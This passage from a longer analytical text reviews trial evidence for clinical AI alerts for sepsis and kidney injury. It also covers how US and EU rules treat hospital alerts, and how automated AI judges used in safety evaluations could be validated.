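| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on past data | The score separates cases from non-cases somewhere | Whether it does so in another hospital |
| Accuracy on local patients | How many cases a threshold catches here, and with how many false alerts | How staff will respond |
| Effect on decisions | Staff test or treat patients differently | Whether the change does patients any good |
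| Effect on patients | Fewer people die or suffer complications | Whether the result would hold elsewhere |

Most products have only the first kind of evidence. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorized, had an AUROC of 0.85 on the data its developers used to build it and 0.81 on outside data. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (Azamfirei, Cehan and colleagues, 2026) points out that these figures don't show faster treatment or better survival.

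Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, screened 438 records and found nine studies that compared the results of care with and without an AI tool whose output clinicians saw while treating patients. Six of the nine were randomized. Care generally became faster or more thorough with the tools. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomized. In the only randomized trial designed mainly to measure deaths, the benefit was concentrated among patients the algorithm had rated high risk.

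### An accurate alert that didn't help

Alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, are a good test of whether accurate alerts benefit patients. The software looks for a rise in creatinine, a waste product in the blood, and doctors diagnose the condition largely by the same rise, so the alerts are almost always right by definition.

In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (2021), Wilson, Martin and colleagues randomized 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. Clinicians received alerts for about half of the patients. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient needed dialysis or died, in 21.3% of cases with an alert and 20.9% without one. The confidence interval for the relative risk ran from 0.93 to 1.13, so it is unlikely that the alerts reduced the risk of these outcomes by more than about 7% in relative terms.

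The alerts led clinicians to order more urine and creatinine tests and to record the diagnosis more often, according to Physician's Weekly. But at the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of patients with an alert died, compared with 8.6% of those without one. These hospitals had 765 of the patients, so if the groups were equal in size, about 60 patients died with alerts and 33 without.

Chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large in a single comparison, and the researchers had planned to analyze each hospital. But they examined several hospitals and outcomes, which makes a chance finding more likely. An earlier trial by Wilson's group found more dialysis among surgical patients, a different harm in a different subgroup. Two unrelated harms could mean that the alerts are risky in several ways, or that both findings are flukes. Wilson had no explanation for the deaths, though in Medical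 Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), he wondered whether doctors had given too much intravenous fluid or become distracted.

Pooled results also show that alerts have more effect on care than on survival. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024) combined 13 studies with a total of 41,837 patients in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*. Alerts were associated with more consultations with kidney specialists, more dialysis and less progression of the injury, but not with fewer deaths.

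### An inaccurate alert that may have helped

Version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model had an AUROC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan, yet one of the more successful trials used it. Between August and December 2019, Tarabichi and colleagues randomized emergency patients whom the model had flagged. For 285 patients, the alert appeared in the record and went to a pharmacist in the emergency department. For the other 313, the software recorded the time of the alert but showed the alert to nobody (ContagionLive, *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics*).

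Patients with a visible alert received antibiotics after 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for those without one. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). Hospital mortality (P = 0.086) and length of stay did not differ significantly, Hospital Healthcare Europe reports.

Faster antibiotics could not plausibly explain all of the extra 1.6 days. Azamfirei and colleagues cite an estimate that each hour of delay raises an adult's risk of death by 4% to 7%. If 15% of patients would otherwise die, receiving antibiotics 42 minutes sooner would prevent four to seven deaths per 1,000 patients. That would add about a sixth of a day per patient over four weeks. The rest must come from chance or from something else the alert changed.

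Tarabichi argued in a Case Western Reserve University article that studies of the score in isolation don't reflect how hospitals would use it. He has a point, because an imperfect alert can still help if it reaches someone whose job is to act on it. But his trial doesn't show that accuracy is unimportant. It included only patients the model had flagged, so it couldn't measure outcomes for patients the model missed. It also tested the alert and the pharmacist together, and a more accurate model might have done better with the same pharmacist.

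Taj and colleagues conclude that benefit seems to depend as much on who receives an alert and what they do with it as on the model. One of their nine studies supports this. At 19 US hospitals, nurses working remotely reviewed the hourly scores of a deterioration model before anyone contacted the ward. Deaths within 30 days of an alert were 16% lower than at hospitals that had not yet introduced the system. However, the hospitals were not randomized, and the study compared the whole system with no system. To separate the model's effect from the effect of who receives its alerts, researchers would have to send the same model's alerts to remote nurses on some wards and directly to ward staff on others.

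### Faster treatment and unchanged mortality

In two other randomized studies, alerts changed care without a visible effect on deaths. One took place in a single emergency department in Thailand, where researchers randomized clusters instead of individual patients. A machine learning alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour of triage from 60% to 68%, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (Al-Juhani, Desoky and colleagues, 2025). If the eight extra patients in every 100 each received antibiotics an hour sooner, the estimate above implies less than one death prevented per 1,000 patients.

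*Effect of Automated Real-Time Feedback on Early-Sepsis Care* describes a trial of 1,377 patients in which software paged clinicians when a patient with suspected sepsis was at risk of missing recommended treatment. Clinicians ordered all the recommended steps for 29.6% of the patients they were paged about and 21.1% of the others, and 22.7% and 17.1% of patients received them all. Mortality was 8.4% among patients whose clinicians were paged and 8.3% among the others. With so few patients, the true difference in mortality could be about three percentage points in either direction.

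A trial would need about 55,000 patients in each group to reliably detect a fall in mortality from 15% to 14.4%, which is roughly what treating patients 42 minutes sooner would achieve. It is therefore unreasonable to conclude from a small trial without a mortality benefit that an alert is useless, or to assume that faster treatment must have saved lives.

### Why less rigorous studies find larger benefits

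*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) pooled 22 studies of 19,580 patients. In the 18 studies that reported deaths, the risk of dying was 19% lower with an alert system (risk ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.91). But only one of the 22 studies, by Tarabichi and colleagues, was randomized, and ten used alerts that were not electronic, such as a notification that staff broadcast in the department.

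Most of the other studies compared patients before and after a hospital introduced alerts, and many chose their patients by a diagnosis of sepsis. An alert can change who gets that diagnosis. Suppose doctors recognise 100 septic patients in a year, and 20 of them die. The next year an alert also identifies 30 milder cases that would have gone unrecorded before, and one of those patients dies.

| | Patients diagnosed | Deaths among them | Mortality |
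|---|---|---|---|
| Before the alert | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| After the alert | 130 | 21 | 16% |

The risk ratio is 0.81, the same as the pooled result, even though the alert saved nobody. Real studies may also have found some true benefit, but this kind of comparison can't measure how much.

Kim and colleagues rated 16 of the 22 studies as having a low risk of bias, which seems generous. Taj and colleagues used the same tool to assess three non-randomized studies and rated none of them as low risk. They note that a low-risk rating means a study is comparable to a well-conducted randomized trial.

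Existing trends in care also make it harder to judge a screening tool's effect. *Digital innovation in healthcare* analysed the records of 718,000 patients in four groups of English hospitals. The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospitals introduced sepsis screening. After the researchers allowed for trends that had begun earlier, the fall was significant in only two of the three groups with a screening tool.

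Ein Alshaeba, Marhoffer and Holleck (2025), in *The Effect of Early Warning Systems for Sepsis on Mortality*, included only randomized trials, seven in total, with 3,409 sepsis patients. The odds ratio for death was 0.84 (confidence interval 0.60 to 1.18), and patients received antibiotics about five minutes sooner. The best estimate is a modest benefit, but the data are also compatible with a large benefit or some harm. The reviewers concluded that there was not enough evidence to recommend sepsis screening, which international guidelines strongly recommend.

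Combining randomized trials with non-randomized studies can hide how little the trials contribute. *Effectiveness of automated alerting system compared to usual care*, a Bayesian analysis, used 30 non-randomized studies to form a starting estimate, then updated it with six randomized trials. It found a risk ratio of 0.71 (95% credible interval 0.62 to 0.81). If those six trials were about as informative as the seven above, they supplied only about a sixth of the information behind that narrow interval.

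According to *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, seven of ten non-randomized studies of kidney alerts found that patients did better, while three randomized trials found less benefit and possible harm.

### What the TREWS study compared

The section on thresholds discussed the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis alert. Prompt confirmation of its alerts was associated with 3.3 percentage points lower mortality. All 6,877 patients in that analysis had an alert, so it can't show what would have happened without TREWS.

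Clinicians also chose which alerts to confirm quickly, and they were probably quicker when the patient had an obvious infection. Patients with confusing signs may do worse regardless of the software, and much of what makes a case confusing never enters the record.

*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, contrasts a prospective trial of TREWS that showed reduced mortality with the failures of Epic's model. It suggests that TREWS did better largely because nurses and intensive care doctors helped to design it. That may be true, but nobody randomized patients to one system or the other, and the commentary omits a randomized trial that favoured Epic's model.

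### The SCREEN trial

*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest randomized test of a sepsis alert, the SCREEN trial, which ran at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia. The alert appeared when a patient had at least two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state.

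SCREEN used a stepped-wedge design, in which every ward eventually gets the alert, in random order. *Statistical analysis plan for the Steppedwedge Cluster Randomized trial* sets out a schedule in which all 45 wards began with hidden alerts and five at a time switched to visible ones, roughly every two months. The trial ran from October 2019 to July 2021. Critical Care Reviews gives the results for 60,055 admissions.

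| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | 0.85 |
| New kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis | 4.5% | 3.6% | 1.20 |
| Emergency calls for cardiac arrest | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.24 |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | 1.30 |
| New multidrug-resistant bacteria | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.88 |

(The ratio for deaths is a relative risk, and the others are odds ratios.)

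Almost the same share of patients died with and without visible alerts, and the 15% reduction appears only after statistical adjustment. Some adjustment is necessary because wards with visible alerts contributed more of their patients late in the trial, during the pandemic. Suppose mortality without alerts would have risen from 2.5% in the early months to 4% in the later ones. If 70% of the patients with hidden alerts came early and 70% of those with visible alerts came late, mortality would be 2.95% with hidden alerts and 3.55% with visible alerts, even if the alerts had no effect. If visible alerts prevented 15% of deaths, mortality in that group would fall to about 3%, nearly the same as in the hidden-alert group.

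The unadjusted figures don't disprove the benefit, but the adjusted effect is so large that it is hard to explain by the changes in care. The trial reported one death prevented for every 206 admissions, or about 143 deaths among the 29,442 patients admitted to wards with visible alerts. Only 4,299 of these patients triggered an alert. Compared with similar patients whose alerts were hidden, about 330 more of them received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, and about 370 more received new antibiotics. The alert would have had to prevent one death for every two or three extra patients treated, far more than such treatments normally achieve. These differences in care are not adjusted for time, and nurses may have watched flagged patients more closely in ways the record doesn't show. Still, the true effect is probably smaller than 15%.

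The same caution applies to the estimates of possible harm, which come from similar adjusted models. Taken at face value, they imply that one extra patient began kidney replacement therapy for about every 140 admissions. Some of these patients may have needed it because they survived. *Electronic sepsis screening and mortality* notes that the rise in emergency calls may not mean there were more cardiac arrests. A hospital that accepts the adjusted figure for deaths as proof of benefit has no good reason to dismiss the figures for harm.

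### What the rules require of hospital alerts

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision support software in the US can avoid regulation as a medical device only if it meets several conditions. One is that clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. In its revised guidance of January 2026, the FDA treats automation bias as a risk and assumes that clinicians facing an urgent decision may have no time for such a review, so software that raises an alarm for a time-critical condition generally remains a device. The revision was more lenient towards software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

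The FDA reviews evidence about a device but does not require each hospital to check the alert threshold on its own patients. A device can also be authorized without proof that it improves survival, as the Sepsis ImmunoScore was.

From January 2025, the federal certification programme for health record software required vendors to tell users the intended purpose of each predictive tool they supply, how they validated it and how accurate it was. Vendors also had to report accuracy on local data and any studies of patient outcomes, but could state that they had no information on either. In December 2025, the office that runs the programme proposed to drop these requirements.

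The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias and override the output. Other articles require developers to test a system against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, and to state its accuracy in the instructions. Hospitals have to follow those instructions and monitor the system in use. But these duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists itself, such as emergency triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

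| | Evidence about the product | Local validation of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FDA review of devices | Required | Not required of each hospital |
| US certification rule from 2025 | Disclosure | Disclosure, if available |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Testing and disclosure | Monitoring in use, but no explicit local test |

These rules leave it to hospitals to check alert thresholds, so none would have forced a hospital to discover that a threshold of 6 on Epic's scale missed two-thirds of its septic patients.

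The EU's requirement about automation bias may also achieve less than it seems to. Physicians with 20 hours of training still followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output, and crowdworkers followed wrong verdicts after several warnings. A developer could satisfy the wording of Article 14 with a clear warning and an override button, but these would be weak evidence that people will catch the system's mistakes. A test that measures how many known errors users catch would be stronger evidence.

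### What official bodies ask of automated graders

Rules for AI safety evaluations are newer and even less specific. The *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is voluntary. It recommends that organisations measure a system's performance in conditions similar to deployment, document how far the results generalise, and evaluate whether their measurement methods work. The last recommendation covers AI judges, since they are measurement methods. But the framework doesn't set a minimum sensitivity or specificity, or specify how many answers people should label.

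The UK AI Security Institute tests AI models but has no legal power to set standards for developers. Its researchers have instead published methods. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) proposes a statistical model that estimates an automated judge's biases, such as a preference for longer answers, together with the quantity of interest. This helps explain why a judge and people disagree, but it still needs human grades to show which of them is right.

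California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to summarise the results, including the role of outside evaluators. A developer can comply without reporting the error rates of its automated judge. The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring validation. Developers who sign it commit to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. An evaluation whose judge wrongly flags a third of safe answers would hardly be internally valid, but the code lets developers decide how to demonstrate validity.

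A more specific standard need not require much labelling. For example, it could require 95% confidence that a judge catches at least 95% of harmful answers and wrongly flags no more than 5% of safe ones. A judge that made no mistakes could pass a test of 59 harmful and 59 safe answers, but most judges make some mistakes and would need more. Harmful answers are also rare. If they make up 3% of the total, people would have to label about 2,000 random answers to find 59, unless they labelled more of the suspicious ones and weighted the results. Several of the judges in the section on AI judges would fail the second requirement however many answers people labelled, because they wrongly flagged between 13% and 17% of safe answers.

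### Strict evidence before use, or earlier use with monitoring

Taj and colleagues want multi-centre randomized trials with outcomes that matter to patients before hospitals adopt AI decision support widely. The kidney alerts are a good argument for such trials. They were accurate and seemed harmless, and non-randomized studies of them were mostly favourable. Wilson's team found the possible increase in deaths only because it hid half of the alerts. Wilson told Medical Xpress that most institutions would not test such things systematically.

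Monitoring after launch would probably not have found the problem. In a hospital with 1,000 septic patients a year and 15% mortality, the death rate can differ by three percentage points between two years through chance alone. If an alert raised mortality by one point, ten more patients would die each year, and the hospital could not distinguish the increase from normal variation. Monitoring is much better at catching technical failures, such as a sudden jump in the number of alerts.

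Waiting for trials can also delay the use of systems that save lives. The remote-nurse system at the 19 US hospitals was associated with 3.0 fewer deaths per 1,000 eligible patients. If that effect is real, waiting two years for proof would mean about 60 more deaths at a hospital with 10,000 such patients a year. Software may also change faster than trials can finish. Researchers published much of the evidence about version 1 of Epic's model after Epic had replaced it in 2022. If every new version needed its own large trial, hospitals might be left using well-tested old software while better versions waited for trials.

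Hospitals can often avoid this choice by randomizing the alert's introduction. Staff and equipment are usually too limited to start everywhere at once, and software can hide an alert for a random half of patients or wards at little cost. Tarabichi's team completed such a trial in about five months. However, if the same doctors treat both groups, they may apply what they learn from the visible alerts to everyone. Randomizing whole wards reduces that problem but doesn't remove it. In SCREEN, nurses still acknowledged alerts for 12% of the flagged patients whose alerts were supposed to be hidden. One hospital will also rarely have enough patients to measure an effect on deaths, so several would have to agree on the same alert, threshold and outcome.

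The evidence required should also depend on what the alert leads to. Azamfirei and colleagues accept that an alert may prompt a new assessment or closer observation, but argue that it should not automatically start antibiotics or invasive procedures. For an alert that only prompts a nurse to check a patient, a good silent trial, a positive net benefit and a randomized introduction seem a reasonable minimum. If an alert starts treatment without a clinician's decision, a false alert harms the patient directly, so the case for a trial beforehand is much stronger.

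The case for early use is weaker for AI judges than for clinical alerts. A hospital may wait years to learn whether an alert saves lives, but evaluators can usually have a few hundred answers labelled within days or weeks, so they lose little by validating a judge before they publish its results. The exception is an urgent test of a model already in use, when a rough figure today may be more useful than a precise one next month. Evaluators can then publish the uncorrected rate with a warning that nobody has validated the judge on these answers, and have people read the flagged answers first. Labelling more answers can't show whether models with better safety scores go on to cause less harm, and finding that out takes much longer.
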